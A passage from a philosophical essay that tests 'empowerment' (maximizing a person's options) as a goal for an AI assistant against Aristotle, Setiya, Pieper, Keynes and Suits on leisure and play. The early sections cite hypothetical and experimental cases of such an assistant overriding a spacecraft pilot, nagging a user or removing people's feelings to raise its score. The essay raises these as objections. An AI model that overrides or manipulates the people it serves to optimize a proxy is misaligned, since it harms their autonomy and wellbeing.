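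Cannell's side could also reply that people who want fun as an end may be making the same mistake as the miser discussed earlier, who wants money as an end even though its value is instrumental. But options resemble the miser's money much more closely than fun does. A person who collected options all her life and never used one would have missed what they were for. If options are valuable because of what people do with them, some of those things must be worth doing, and playing the guitar is plausibly one of them.

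Byrnes also worried about an assistant that gets very good at raising the score. Fun and friendship may go along with empowerment in ordinary life, but a powerful optimizer would look for cases where they don't. Byrnes imagines a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. If people would be more empowered with the contracts and without the feelings, the optimizer could raise the score by removing the feelings, which Byrnes would want to keep anyway.

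Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Cannell's post, made a related point using music. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had tried to explain human values, including the love of music, by surprising compressibility, roughly the discovery of patterns that allow a shorter description. Steiner agreed that music is compressible, but said that a machine seeking only compressibility would not produce music. Similarly, people want pleasant things for other reasons and then notice that those things are also empowering. Ada's guitar may well give her some options, but a search for the most empowering evening probably wouldn't select playing it.

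### Saving options and spending them

Steiner's main objection was that an assistant that wants someone to be powerful is "against" that person using the power, because doing so may use it up. For example, a free evening is valuable to Ada because she can do many things with it, but once she starts to play, she gives up the others. An assistant that tried to preserve her options all evening would keep interrupting her.

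Another commenter found a case of this in a separate experiment by Du and colleagues, whose robot did well on the grid of blocks. Their software helped people land a simulated spacecraft, but when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, it tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can still go many places, unlike one on the ground. Cannell replied that a better setting fixed this, and that the game was too short to show where maximizing empowerment leads over the long run. With limited fuel and a life to lead after the mission, landing safely would also be the empowering choice. That is a fair answer about spacecraft, but it depends on there being something useful to do after the landing, and Ada's evening may have nothing comparable after it.

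Byrnes's general objection was that an assistant that always acts to give Ada more options later would never favor her using them now, because there would always be a later time to save them for. Cannell suggested having the AI maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date. If that date were 2048, the AI's goal would not depend on how people used their empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that such an AI would avoid this particular problem.

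Ada could try the same thing with her week, having the assistant build up her options until Friday evening and then ignore how she used them. This would protect her weekend from nagging, but only because the assistant would no longer have any reason to prefer a good weekend to a dull one. Until Friday evening, it would still rank playing the guitar by its consequences.

Cannell conceded that empowerment captures only the long-term part of what people value, which is why he put "almost" in his title. He thought many apparent exceptions were exchanges of one kind of power for another, since money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. But he accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception. The meal's value is short-term, so an assistant concerned only with empowerment would tell the diner to save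 the money.

Ada's guitar playing is like the meal, at least when she plays alone and isn't trying to improve. Calling its value "short-term" is slightly misleading, though, because she may love playing for fifty years, and those evenings could be a large part of what makes her life go well. A measure that counts each evening only for what comes afterwards leaves out this value, even if it covers a longer period.

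### The last free evening

The reply does apply to some leisure. If practice would eventually let Ada perform at weddings, an evening with the guitar could help give her a new option, just as the bookkeeping course did. Rest counts when it restores her, and playing in a band counts when it brings her useful friends. But each activity counts only for what it adds to her later options.

Suppose Ada mildly enjoys carpentry and loves the guitar, and that carpentry would give her one more way to earn money. Carpentry scores higher, because the measure doesn't count how much she enjoys either activity. On an evening when she does play the guitar, practicing scales scores higher than playing songs she already knows, as long as the scales improve her more. Once she is good enough to play at weddings, further playing counts only if it keeps up her skill or brings some other benefit that the measure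 includes.

The gap is widest on the dying Ada's last free evening, when every activity scores zero. She will never sell any carpentry or play at a wedding. An early night no longer has a purpose either, because it was what Aristotle called relaxation, rest taken in order to work again. She might still want to play the guitar and have her friends there, although none of them will ever be able to do her a favour.

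People facing death may want unusual things, so Ada's choice on her last evening isn't a reliable guide to what she should do on an ordinary evening. The argument requires only that some last evenings are better than others. An evening of music with friends is better than one of pain and boredom, and the difference can't be yield, because neither evening has any. It would be strange if music and company had this value only on the last evening, since she enjoys them in much the same way on all the others.

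Old age raises a milder version of the same problem. The people in Mak and colleagues' surveys were in their early to mid seventies on average, and most were retired. Someone who learns a new skill at 75 has fewer years to use it than someone who learns it at 25, so a measure that values hobbies for the options they build will tend to value them less when people have more time for them.

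## Aristotle's activities that are complete while they are being done

If one last evening can be better than another even though nothing follows from either, the difference must lie in the evenings themselves. Aristotle described it by distinguishing things we do that are still on the way to their end, which he called *kinesis* (translated as "movement" or "process"), from those that already contain their end, which he called *energeia* ("activity" or "actuality"). Because Aristotle also used *energeia* more broadly, "complete activity" is a clearer English name for this narrow sense.

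### Seeing and building

In *Metaphysics* IX.6, Aristotle begins with the example of slimming. People slim in order to be thin, and while they are slimming they have not yet reached that goal. Aristotle concludes that slimming is not an action, or at least not a complete one. Seeing, by contrast, is complete while it is being done, because someone looking at the sea has already seen it.

He shows this by comparing two forms of a verb. We are seeing and have seen at the same time, and the same is true of thinking and living well. But nobody is learning a thing and has learned it at the same time, or is building a house and has built it, since the house does not exist until the building is over.

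The English perfect tense is slippery, so the test needs some care. Penner (1970), in *Verbs and the identity of actions*, states it as a matter of what follows from what. "I am gazing at the statue" entails "I have gazed at the statue", whereas "I am walking from the library to Nassau Hall" entails that I have not yet walked from the library to Nassau Hall. Penner adds that "have gazed" must not imply that the gazing has stopped, and that both sentences must be about the very same action. Without that last condition, a builder halfway through a tenth house would pass the test on the strength of the other nine. (Penner offers this version as a starting point and goes on to dispute some of its details.)

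In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, Aristotle draws a similar contrast without appealing to grammar. Seeing is complete at any moment because it needs nothing later to complete its form. Building a temple is complete only at the final moment, or over the whole time it takes. Its stages, such as fitting the stones together and fluting the columns, differ from each other and from making the temple. Pleasure resembles seeing because no pleasure has to last longer to count as a pleasure.

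This is why stopping early spoils a process but not a complete activity. If the money runs out after the builders have laid only the base, they have worked for years and there is no temple. If Ada gives up her bookkeeping unit halfway and the deadline passes, she can't take the job. But if the phone rings after she has played the guitar for twenty minutes, the interruption doesn't make that playing incomplete.

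Ada has still lost the other forty. A person can have more or less of an activity that is complete at every moment, so an assistant would misunderstand Aristotle if it concluded that interrupting her takes nothing from her.

Aristotle also points out that a process has to stop when it succeeds. Someone who is thin enough has no more slimming to do, but nobody reaches a point at which living well is finished. He explains in the *Ethics* that people stop looking and listening because they get tired.

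"Complete" describes the form of an activity, not its worth. Staring at a wall is as complete as looking at the sea. For Aristotle, seeing is best when an eye in good condition is directed at the finest thing it can see, but the tense test doesn't assess the condition of the eye or the quality of what it sees. So the test can't establish that Ada's playing is worthwhile, only that if it is, its worth need not depend on a result.

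### Symphonies and jigsaws

The philosopher John Ackrill raised the best-known difficulty in 1965, and Polansky (1982) sets it out in *Aristotle's Demarcation of the Senses of Energeia in Metaphysics IX,6*. Hearing and enjoying ought to be complete activities, but nobody can say during the slow movement of a symphony that they have heard the symphony, and once they have heard it, they are no longer hearing it. Hearing a symphony therefore fails the test, just as building does. Walking, which Aristotle lists as a process, raises the opposite problem. It passes the test if we leave out the destination, because anyone who is walking has already walked.

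Polansky replies that Aristotle never meant the tenses as a criterion for sorting verbs. Aristotle tells his readers to grasp actuality by analogy rather than look for a definition, and the verb forms only support the claim that some actions contain their ends. On Polansky's reading, those actions are all part of the mental life of animals: perceiving, thinking, feeling, wanting and choosing. Walking is therefore a process even when it is aimless, and "I have walked", said while still walking, means only "I have walked this far". A symphony takes time, but perceiving it is taking in its form, and Polansky holds that this perception is complete at every moment, even when its object is moving.

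The reply works better for walking than for the symphony. Someone who has never heard the piece doesn't know how it ends, so it is hard to see how they could grasp its whole form during the opening bars. Polansky's restriction is also awkward to apply to Ada. Moving her fingers over the strings is a bodily movement, so her playing would be a process, and only her hearing and enjoying it would be complete. Aristotle's musician in the *Ethics* fits this reading, since he is active "with his hearing in reference to tunes". But many guitarists would say they enjoy the playing as well as the sound.

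A simpler reply is that the test sorts descriptions of activities. Between eight and nine, Ada is "playing the guitar", which passes the test, and also "playing a certain song from beginning to end", which fails it until the last chord. The concertgoer is both listening to music and hearing a symphony. In each case, one performance has two true descriptions. The drawback of this reply is that activities no longer divide neatly into two kinds. Even building a house becomes a complete activity if we describe it as working with wood in the open air, which some people would enjoy doing for a weekend.

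I think this drawback is acceptable, since most hobbies need the same treatment. A jigsaw ends with its last piece, a jumper with its last stitch and a crossword with its last clue. By the tense test, doing a thousand-piece jigsaw is a process. Yet hardly anyone does one to own a finished jigsaw, and most go back in the box. The activity passes the test if we describe it as fitting pieces together on a wet afternoon, without mentioning the finished picture.

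Which description matters depends on what the person cares about. Suppose the cat scatters the puzzle when there are ten pieces to go. One person doesn't mind, because the afternoon was pleasant, while another is really upset. For the second person, finishing was part of the point, even though nothing would come of it afterwards. (Goals that matter only inside an activity are typical of games.) A process can therefore have final value, so an assistant can't assume that an activity with an end point is only a means.

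### A passage that may be in the wrong place

Classicists disagree about whether the passage with the tense test belongs in the *Metaphysics*. M. F. Burnyeat argued in 2008, in an article reprinted as *Kinēsis vs. energeia* (2022), that it doesn't fit the programme of Book IX and that editors should stop printing it there. He suggests it got into the text from a marginal note, though he accepts that Aristotle probably wrote it. He thinks the passage concerns verbal aspect rather than tense. Aspect is whether a verb presents an action as complete or still under way. He also argues that the distinction the passage draws occurs nowhere else in Aristotle, and warns readers not to carry it over into the *Ethics*.

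According to Chame (2022), in *The Non-kinetic Origins of Aristotle's Concept of Ἐνέργεια*, many scholars have accepted Burnyeat's results, but others have not. Gonzalez (2019), in *Being as Activity*, rejects all the arguments and holds that Book IX needs the passage because the passage connects being actual with being an end. Chame finds the same distinction in the *Protrepticus*, an early work in which Aristotle repeatedly contrasts seeing and thinking with housebuilding. If Chame is right, the distinction is not unique to the disputed lines. The debate was still going on in 2025, when the journal *Aristotelica* published a paper by Gonzalez on how ancient readers understood the passage, together with a response by Silvia Fazzo.

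This matters less to the study of leisure than to editors of Aristotle. If Burnyeat is right, nobody should use the tense test to explain what Aristotle meant in the *Ethics*. But the *Ethics* has its own example, the building of a temple, which is enough to explain why an interrupted process fails and an interrupted pleasure doesn't.

### Finishing things

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has revived the distinction to explain midlife crises. He calls activities "telic", from the Greek *telos* ("goal"), if they "aim at terminal states, at which they are finished and thus exhausted", as quoted in Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day*. Writing a paper and walking home are telic. Atelic activities have no end point. Setiya's examples in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* include reading and spending time with friends. Linguists have a quick test for the difference, which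 is that you can stop strolling but can't finish strolling. Setiya's atelic category is broader than Aristotle's, because it includes a walk with no destination.

Setiya's argument began with his own success. He would finish a paper, publish it, and write another. To pursue a project is to try to complete it, and completing it ends your involvement with something that gave you direction. If your projects give your life meaning, you keep removing that meaning by succeeding, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Setiya recommends keeping your projects but finding more of the value in their atelic counterparts, which most projects have. Writing a philosophy book, for example, is also thinking about philosophy.

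Kauppinen denies that finishing a project removes it from your life. Someone who earns a philosophy degree can learn which questions are worth pursuing and how to pursue them. Someone who practises an instrument masters one technique after another, and each makes later ones possible. This is a good answer to the charge of futility. It also implies that a finished project is valuable partly for what it makes possible, which is close to what an option-counting measure rewards, though Kauppinen is interested in whether a life makes progress, not in how many options it contains.

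He has two further objections. A life made up only of aimless walks, smoking weed and seeing friends would give nobody much reason for pride or admiration (Setiya doesn't recommend such a life either). And the atelic side of a project can't make up for a worthless aim. For example, an accountant who uses complex mathematics to swindle pensioners should take no comfort from how absorbing the mathematics is.

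That seems right about the accountant, whose aim is harmful, but it is less convincing when the aim is merely unimportant, such as finishing a jigsaw. In *Midlife*, a review of Setiya's book, Ridge (2022) objects to Kauppinen that people can try hard to reach an end without valuing it, as in some party games.

Ridge also doubts that atelic activities are as inexhaustible as Setiya needs them to be. In endless ping-pong, two players try to keep the ball going for as long as possible. The game has no winning state, so it is atelic, but eventually someone tires and misses. The players can start again, but so can chess players, and chess is telic. Parenting, one of Setiya's favourite examples, consists largely of small tasks with end points, such as getting a child to brush his teeth, and preparing the child to leave home takes eighteen years of hard work. Ridge would find purely atelic activities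 very boring.

Kauppinen suggests a middle category, "weakly atelic" activities, for cases like parenting or running a dog shelter. These activities have no finishing point, but they have an aim beyond themselves, and a person can do them badly. The good they do lasts only as long as someone keeps doing them, whereas a canal remains after the digging is finished.

Most of this dispute is about what gives a whole life its meaning, and Ada's evening can be worth having without doing that. Kauppinen himself allows that an experience can affect someone deeply without giving their life a point. The objections do weaken any suggestion that only atelic activities are worth caring about, and an assistant that kept Ada from ever finishing anything would be no better than one that kept her from playing.

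### What an end state can record

Later in Book IX, in lines that Polansky quotes, Aristotle says that an activity with a product is in the thing being made, as weaving is in the cloth, while an activity without one is in the person doing it, as seeing is in the one who sees. A successful process therefore often leaves something that a list of states can record, such as a house or a canal, whereas an hour of seeing or playing may leave nothing to record.

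The consequence is easy to state formally. Write an evening as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s_T is the state at bedtime. A measure defined on end states gives the evening the score

score = f(s_T)

where f can be any rule at all, including a count of the options open from s_T. Two evenings that end in the same state must get the same score. Suppose Ada plays the guitar on one evening and stares at the wall on another, and that both leave her and the world exactly alike at bedtime. No choice of f can then rank the playing higher. The 3 bits that Ada's evening scored earlier came from a particular formula, but replacing the formula with another rule about end states would not help.

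Still, f can count any memory or better mood that a complete activity leaves. Some processes also leave nothing behind, as when a finished jigsaw goes back in its box as the same thousand pieces. A measure on end states misses whatever was good about an evening but left no trace. This happens with many complete activities and some processes.

It also doesn't follow that states are the wrong things to score. A measure could add up a value for every moment,

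score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T)

and r could give credit for each minute in which Ada is playing. Complete activities suit this kind of score rather well. At any minute it is already true that she is playing, whereas no single minute of work on the base makes it true that the builders have made a temple. The states would have to describe the right things, though. If Polansky is right that complete activities are mental, a microphone in the kitchen could pick up the chords and still miss what mattered.

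Even if a measure that counts options recorded the moments, it would count Ada's option to play and not her playing, as with the ninth outcome earlier. Before his slimming example, Aristotle draws a parallel contrast between a person who is seeing and one who has sight but has shut their eyes. Both have the capacity to see, but only the first is exercising it. To distinguish them, the measure would have to count being in a state as well as being able to reach it.

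## Leisure from Aristotle to Pieper

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that happiness must be an activity, because if it were only a disposition, someone who slept through life could have it. The sleeper might also have many options, so having options isn't enough for a good life. Aristotle then asks which activities people choose for their own sake. His answer depends on dividing life into three parts, whereas English speakers usually divide it into work and time off.

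Aristotle calls work *ascholia*, literally "lack of leisure". People work for something they don't have yet, such as a harvest or a victory. Relaxation, *anapausis*, is the rest they take so that they can work again. Leisure, *schole*, is time for activities they choose for their own sake. Ada's early night and her evening with the guitar are both "time off", but if she goes to bed early to be fit for the office, Aristotle would treat the sleep as part of her working life.

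Plato's *Laws* followed the usual Greek division of life into serious business and play. According to Solmsen (1964), in *Leisure and Play in Aristotle's Ideal State*, Aristotle broke with this division by grouping play with business, as an interruption of it, and contrasting leisure with both. Solmsen suspects that most Greeks of the time would have found the distinction artificial.

### Amusement as medicine

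Aristotle concedes that amusement seems to be an end in itself, since people choose it even though it often harms their health and property. Tyrants, who can do almost anything they like, spend their free time on it. He doesn't accept their choice as good evidence, because power doesn't bring good judgment, and children also think that whatever they value is best.

Aristotle's main argument is that if amusement were the goal of life, people would endure a lifetime of hardship in order to amuse themselves, which he finds childish. He prefers a saying of Anacharsis, a legendary Scythian sage, that we should amuse ourselves in order to exert ourselves. Nobody can work without a break, so people relax for the sake of the activity that follows, and what they do for the sake of something else can't be the goal of life.

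In the next chapter of Book 10, Aristotle argues that work can't be the goal either, because we are busy so that we can have leisure. Anyone who turned friends into enemies just to have battles to fight would seem murderous, he says. Politicians want power, reputation or the happiness of their fellow citizens, and none of these is the same as political activity. Relaxation is therefore for the sake of work, and work is for the sake of leisure, which has no further purpose.

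This argument is more convincing against the view that amusement is the single goal of a life than against the view that it has any final value. A game of cards between shifts might refresh the players and be worth playing even if it didn't. In *Politics*, Aristotle compares amusements to medicines, but he admits that people often amuse themselves for the pleasure as well as for a further purpose. He also assumes that amusement is trivial, which the philosopher of games Bernard Suits later disputed.

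Aristotle also says in the *Politics* that the pleasures of relaxation exist for the sake of the past, because they relieve toil that people have already gone through. Suppose a hot bath eases Ada's back after a day of lifting boxes but leaves her no fitter for tomorrow. The bath has relaxed her, but her options are the same as before. So a measure that counts future options misses some of the value even of relaxation.

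### Why teach a child music?

Aristotle's best example of leisure is music, which Greek boys learned at school along with reading and writing, gymnastics and sometimes drawing. Reading and writing help with making money, running a household, politics and further study. Drawing makes people better judges of art, and gymnastics makes them healthy and strong. Music does none of these things, but earlier generations still taught it. Aristotle concludes that they must have meant it for leisure, and he quotes Homer on guests sitting in a hall listening to a minstrel.

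Aristotle's argument by elimination works only if his list of music's uses is complete, and two chapters later he adds another use. He says music forms character, because rhythms and melodies imitate qualities such as anger and courage, and listeners come to feel what they hear. Solmsen points out that Aristotle writes much more about this effect than about music's worth in leisure.

For Aristotle, good character consists largely in enjoying the right things. A child who learns to love good melodies, for example, will use that capacity mainly to enjoy them. So although someone who counts options could treat a better character as a result like any other, the training that produces it leads back to enjoyment.

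Aristotle also asks why children should learn to play music when they could listen to professionals, as the kings of Persia did, since nobody thinks people must learn to cook to enjoy their dinner. He answers that people who have never performed are rarely good judges of performance, and that children need something to do, which is why he praises the inventor of the rattle. He thinks they should stop well short of competition standard and may give up playing when they are older.

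Aristotle reports the common view that no free man would play or sing unless he was drunk or joking, and he would probably have told Ada to stop playing the guitar and listen to a better musician. His case for teaching something useless still supports her, provided that playing can be as much an end as listening, and he gives no good reason why it couldn't be.

### What a recovery score records

The extra bit that Ada gained from an early night when she was exhausted is relaxation in Aristotle's sense, and the measure counts it correctly. A designer who gave the assistant a sleep tracker and a schedule of breaks would measure relaxation more accurately but would still leave out leisure.

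Goldstraw (2024) points out in *Marx on Leisure* that Aristotle uses "leisure" in two ways. Sometimes it means the free time a person needs before they can pursue anything as an end, and sometimes it means the condition they are in while doing so. A count of options can reflect free time, so Ada's score may well rise if her boss cancels an evening meeting. But it can't reflect the condition, because it ignores what she then does with the evening.

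Aristotle thought a whole state could be bad at leisure. Sparta trained its citizens for war and won an empire, then lost it because nobody had taught them how to live in peace. He compared such states to iron that loses its temper when it isn't used. The empire gave the Spartans many options, but conquest was the only thing they knew how to do well.

*Aristotle's Defense of the Theoretical Life* (Roochnik 2008) explains why Aristotle thought that means need a limit. He regarded goods such as money as tools, and the use of a tool determines how much of it is worth having. There is always more money to be had, so a person who treats it as an end never has enough. A plain count of options has no highest value either. Heitzig and Potham's metric does have an optimum, but that is because people make mistakes, not because anyone has found something worth doing.

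### Who can be at leisure?

Aristotle quotes a proverb that there is no leisure for slaves. In his ideal city, the citizens have leisure because other people do the work. Farmers, craftsmen and traders aren't citizens, and women don't have leisure either.

Two claims are mixed up here. The first, that people who spend all their time on necessities have no leisure, is true and could equally be used to argue against slavery. The second, that some people are by nature unfit for anything better, is false. The argument that work is for the sake of leisure depends only on the first claim. It doesn't even require a leisured class, since a person could work part of the time and spend the rest at leisure, as *Aristotle on Work vs. Leisure* notes.

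A second restriction, which is harder to remove, is that Aristotle seems to reserve the highest leisure for philosophers. The *Ethics* describes contemplation as the only activity that people love purely for its own sake, since it produces nothing beyond the contemplating. Solmsen thinks the *Politics* is less restrictive and offers music to citizens because most of them aren't philosophers. Roochnik disagrees, arguing that Book VII as a whole favours the theoretical life.

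In *Aristotle and the Problem of Universal Accessibility in Leisure*, Deng (2024) treats this as a contradiction to resolve, because Aristotle also says in the *Politics* that the best life is the same for each person and for the city as a whole. Some scholars distinguish two kinds of leisure, contemplative for philosophers and practical for everyone else. Deng objects that this only renames an old dispute about whether happiness is purely intellectual or includes the moral virtues. Others broaden contemplation to include reading, chess or even stray everyday thoughts. Deng replies that people read and play chess for pleasure or friendship, so these activities have purposes outside themselves.

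This second objection is doubtful. Aristotle says that contemplation has its own proper pleasure and counts this in its favour. If pleasure doesn't turn contemplation into a means, it needn't turn chess into one. Friendship is a better example of an outside purpose, but a person can enjoy a friend's company as part of the game.

Deng's own solution is to redefine leisure as a *hexis*, a stable state of having certain faculties without yet using them, as a sleeping geometer still knows geometry. The Greek words for leisure and *hexis* may share a root meaning "to have". The definition also fits Aristotle's remarks that leisure can turn out well or, as it did for the Spartans, badly. On this definition, everybody can have leisure, since everybody has the relevant faculties.

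But this makes leisure universal only by treating it as something other than an end. An unused faculty is much like an option, and a measure that counts options could easily include it. Aristotle's sleeper also has faculties he isn't using, and a slave may have every human faculty but no free evening in which to use them. Deng's account fits the leisure that makes a good activity possible, but the leisure people work for must be the activity itself.

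### Otium, free time and jam tomorrow

The Romans called leisure *otium* and, like the Greeks, named business as its absence (*negotium*). Solmsen regards *otium* as indebted to the Greek idea, though with many nuances of its own. In *On the Shortness of Life*, the Stoic philosopher Seneca mocked rich men who fussed for hours over their hair or their collections of bronzes and called this leisure. He thought they were busy with nothing, and that only people who made time for wisdom were at leisure.

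Karl Marx, writing in the nineteenth century, dropped the requirement that people be rich or wise. Goldstraw traces a change in his view. The young Marx imagined a society in which a person could hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon, so that necessary work would itself become free activity. In *Capital* he was less hopeful. He argued that some labour is necessary under any system and that the "realm of freedom" begins only where that labour stops, which is why he was interested in a shorter working day.

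On Goldstraw's interpretation, Marx saw leisure as only one part of free time. Leisure is artistic, scientific or other activity in which people develop and express themselves, while free time also includes rest, idleness and consumption. Goldstraw admits that Marx wrote little about leisure directly. In one passage, Marx describes all free time as time for free development, which Goldstraw takes to mean that people could use all their free time for that purpose.

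Marx's account of leisure would suit Ada better than Aristotle's does. Aristotle thought of leisure as sharing in something divine, which requires excellence a person has already achieved. Marx thought of it as simply human, so learning counts, and Ada can be at leisure while fumbling a new chord. In his account, everyone also does a share of the necessary work. But it still excludes Ada if she plays the same three songs absent-mindedly and has no wish to develop, which seems too strict.

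Bertrand Russell's essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) made a more practical case for leisure. Russell argued that leisure for a few had once depended on the labour of many, but that machines had removed this need and four hours of work a day would be enough. He gave the example of a factory that learns to make twice as many pins in the same time. A sensible society would halve the hours, he wrote, but in practice the hours stay the same, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs while the rest are overworked.

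Russell blamed a morality that admires production and is suspicious of enjoyment. He observed that people praise the butcher and the baker for earning money but think it frivolous to enjoy the food, unless the eater wants strength for more work. A measure that counts options treats Ada's dinner the same way. Russell weakened his point by predicting that shorter hours would also produce better science, painting and medicine. These may be good reasons for a four-hour day, but they again justify leisure by its results.

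In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes described the underlying habit more exactly as "purposiveness", which means caring more about the remote results of our actions than about their own quality. His purposive man doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. He always puts off enjoyment to the future.

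If each evening is valuable only for what it makes possible the next evening, the value is always put off. Byrnes made the same objection to an assistant that always saves Ada's options for later. But Keynes thought purposiveness had been useful while people were poor, and that it would remain reasonable to be purposive for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. If Ada is taking the bookkeeping course to support a sick parent, studying tonight is not foolish.

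Keynes expected that within a hundred years people in rich countries might work fifteen hours a week and struggle to fill their free time. The prediction was far off, as Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* says, but Keynes's description of purposiveness doesn't depend on it. If anything, a rich person who keeps working for the sake of further work is a better example of the habit than a poor person who does the same.

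### Pieper and the world of total work

The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper published the fullest modern defence of the older idea, *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*, in 1948, when his country was in ruins. He begins with the obvious objection that people rebuilding their houses have no time to discuss leisure, and answers that they will have to decide what kind of life the houses are for.

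Pieper worried about a world of "total work", in which everything is judged by its usefulness and a person is above all a worker. Such a society can have short working hours and still judge sleep, study and holidays by what they contribute to production. He argued that philosophy can't survive there, because it ceases to be philosophy once it serves ends other than its own. He saw even the phrase "intellectual worker" as a bad sign, since it implied that thinking deserves respect only as another form of labour.

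Pieper's account of leisure rested on a disagreement with Kant about knowledge. Medieval philosophers had distinguished *ratio*, the step-by-step effort of searching and proving, from *intellectus*, simply seeing what is there, as when someone looks at a rose. Kant recognised only *ratio*. Pieper thought this view had encouraged people to distrust anything that came easily and to assume that whatever is hard must be good. He followed Thomas Aquinas, who held that virtue lies in the good rather than in the difficult.

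Pieper groups leisure with the seeing. He describes it as an attitude in which a person stops trying to control things and lets them be. He compares it to falling asleep, which nobody can do by trying harder, and suggests that sleeplessness and the inability to be at leisure are related. But Whitmer stresses in *Cult* that Pieper's leisure is closer to our idea of school than to a rest from work, and can take a good deal of effort. Ada could therefore concentrate hard on a difficult piece and still be at leisure, as long as she was attending to the music rather than using it to get something.

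For Pieper, free time doesn't guarantee leisure. The main obstacle he discusses is *acedia*, a term from medieval lists of sins that people usually translate as "sloth". He thought this a bad translation, because acedia is a refusal to be what God intends one to be, a kind of sadness at one's own higher calling. It can show itself in a person who can't stop working as easily as in one who is bored all weekend. Its opposite is a cheerful acceptance of oneself and the world rather than hard work.

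Pieper's most relevant claim for assistants is that a break from work, whether an hour or three weeks, is still part of work if its purpose is to make more work possible. Leisure refreshes people, but that isn't what makes it leisure. He remarks that someone who says prayers at bedtime may sleep better for it, but nobody prays in order to fall asleep. He adds that people who want leisure only for refreshment won't find the deepest refreshment it can give.

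This last claim is about psychology, and Pieper has no data to support it. The people in Sonnentag and Niessen's experiments felt better after a researcher told them to think about a hobby, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require the right attitude. The main distinction still holds. An assistant that tells Ada to play for half an hour because she will concentrate better tomorrow has given her a reason to take a break, but it hasn't explained why the playing is worthwhile.

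### Leisure without worship

Pieper's final step is the most controversial. He argues that leisure is fullest in celebration, and that people can celebrate only if they think the world is fundamentally good. The strongest way to affirm this is to praise the God who made it, so leisure ultimately depends on worship. People withdraw a feast day from ordinary use, just as they withdraw the land for a temple. Without worship, in his view, holidays turn into breaks or into artificial festivals that the state invents.

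A secular reader can accept almost everything before this step and stop there. Many holidays began in religion, but people can keep a custom after giving up the belief behind it. Ada can think a song is good without having a view on whether creation is good. On Goldstraw's interpretation, Marx offers a different foundation, since he treats leisure as the fulfilment of human nature without appealing to the divine.

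Pieper could answer that these separate affirmations are fragile. People who regard everything else as raw material will need a reason to exempt the hour with the guitar, and they will feel constant pressure to make it useful. This is a fair warning, partly supported by hobbies that turn into businesses, but it shows only that leisure needs some protection. Worship is one form of protection, and a law against working on Sundays or a friend who says "leave her alone, she's playing" might be another.

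Egalitarians object that some people's leisure depends on other people's work. Aristotle's citizens relied on slaves, and telling an exhausted cleaner with two jobs that leisure is an attitude of the soul could be a way to avoid discussing her hours. Pieper partly recognized this problem. He didn't want to reserve leisure for a cultivated class, and he argued for freeing people from complete dependence on work through property, limits on state power, and a richer inner life. Marx's demand for a shorter working day is more concrete, but it is compatible with Pieper's proposals. The cleaner needs free time first, though Pieper is right that it won't be enough if she can use it only to recover.

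Pieper's title raises a last difficulty. If leisure matters because it is the basis of culture, he seems to be recommending it for its results, as Russell did with science and painting. His remark about bedtime prayers suggests the answer. Leisure may well produce philosophy, songs and festivals, and these may be reasons for a government to protect it. But they needn't be Ada's reasons for playing the guitar, and if producing culture became her only reason, her playing would be work rather than leisure.

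## Play and games as chosen restriction

Ten years before Pieper called leisure the basis of culture, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga made much the same claim for play. *Homo Ludens* (1938) traced law, poetry, ritual and even war back to it. Huizinga described play as an activity that people take up freely and know to be separate from ordinary life. It has its own rules, a limited time and a set place, such as a card table or a tennis court. It absorbs the players and earns them nothing, and the groups that form around it tend to keep secrets.

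The French sociologist Roger Caillois disputed two of these marks in *Man, Play and Games* (1958). He thought secrecy was almost the opposite of play, because play tends to put mysteries on show. He also objected that saying play earns nothing would exclude gambling, although a roulette table has its own place, hours and rules. Gambling moves money between people without creating any wealth, so he preferred to call play "unproductive". *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) lists his other criteria: play is voluntary, separate from everyday life, uncertain in its outcome, bound by rules and imaginary. Caillois thought that rules and make-believe seldom go together. Chess has strict rules and little make-believe, while children playing pirates use a lot of make-believe and few strict rules.

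Caillois held that play leaves things as they were when it began, apart from any money that changes hands. The 3-bit score recorded something similar about Ada's evening with the guitar. But neither writer's list explains why people would accept rules that make a task harder, which is the question the philosopher Bernard Suits started from.

### Golf, a mountain and a race

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as his main example of a word that can't be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, but Suits defined it in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has three main parts, which he had already explained one by one in *The Elements of Sport* (1973).

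A game has a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in golf or standing on a summit in climbing. Suits called this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, "game". A game also has constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in the hole. A boxer could keep his opponent on the floor for a count of ten by shooting him, but that wouldn't win the match.

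The remaining part of the definition is the lusory attitude, in which players accept the rules just so that the activity can take place. Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006) explains why the definition needs this. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would gladly give up the inefficient method. A climber who walks past the cable car does so because he wants to go up on foot.

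Suits illustrates the attitude with two travellers. Smith is going from A to C to hear a concert and finds that a rule closes the quickest road, which runs through B. He asks Jones, who is also going to C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he is in a race. He wants to reach C without going through B, and before Robinson does, but he doesn't much care about being at C.

One objection is that a race could let its runners take the shortest line, straight across the infield, and still be a race. Mitchell (2020), in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this is a different, shorter race with prohibitions of its own, since the runners may not ride bicycles or set bear traps. This is a good reply, but the definition still doesn't cover all play. Ada's guitar playing has no obvious prelusory goal, unless the goal is to fill the kitchen with music and she has chosen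 not to use the radio, which would be easier. Pretending to be a pirate fits the definition even less well.

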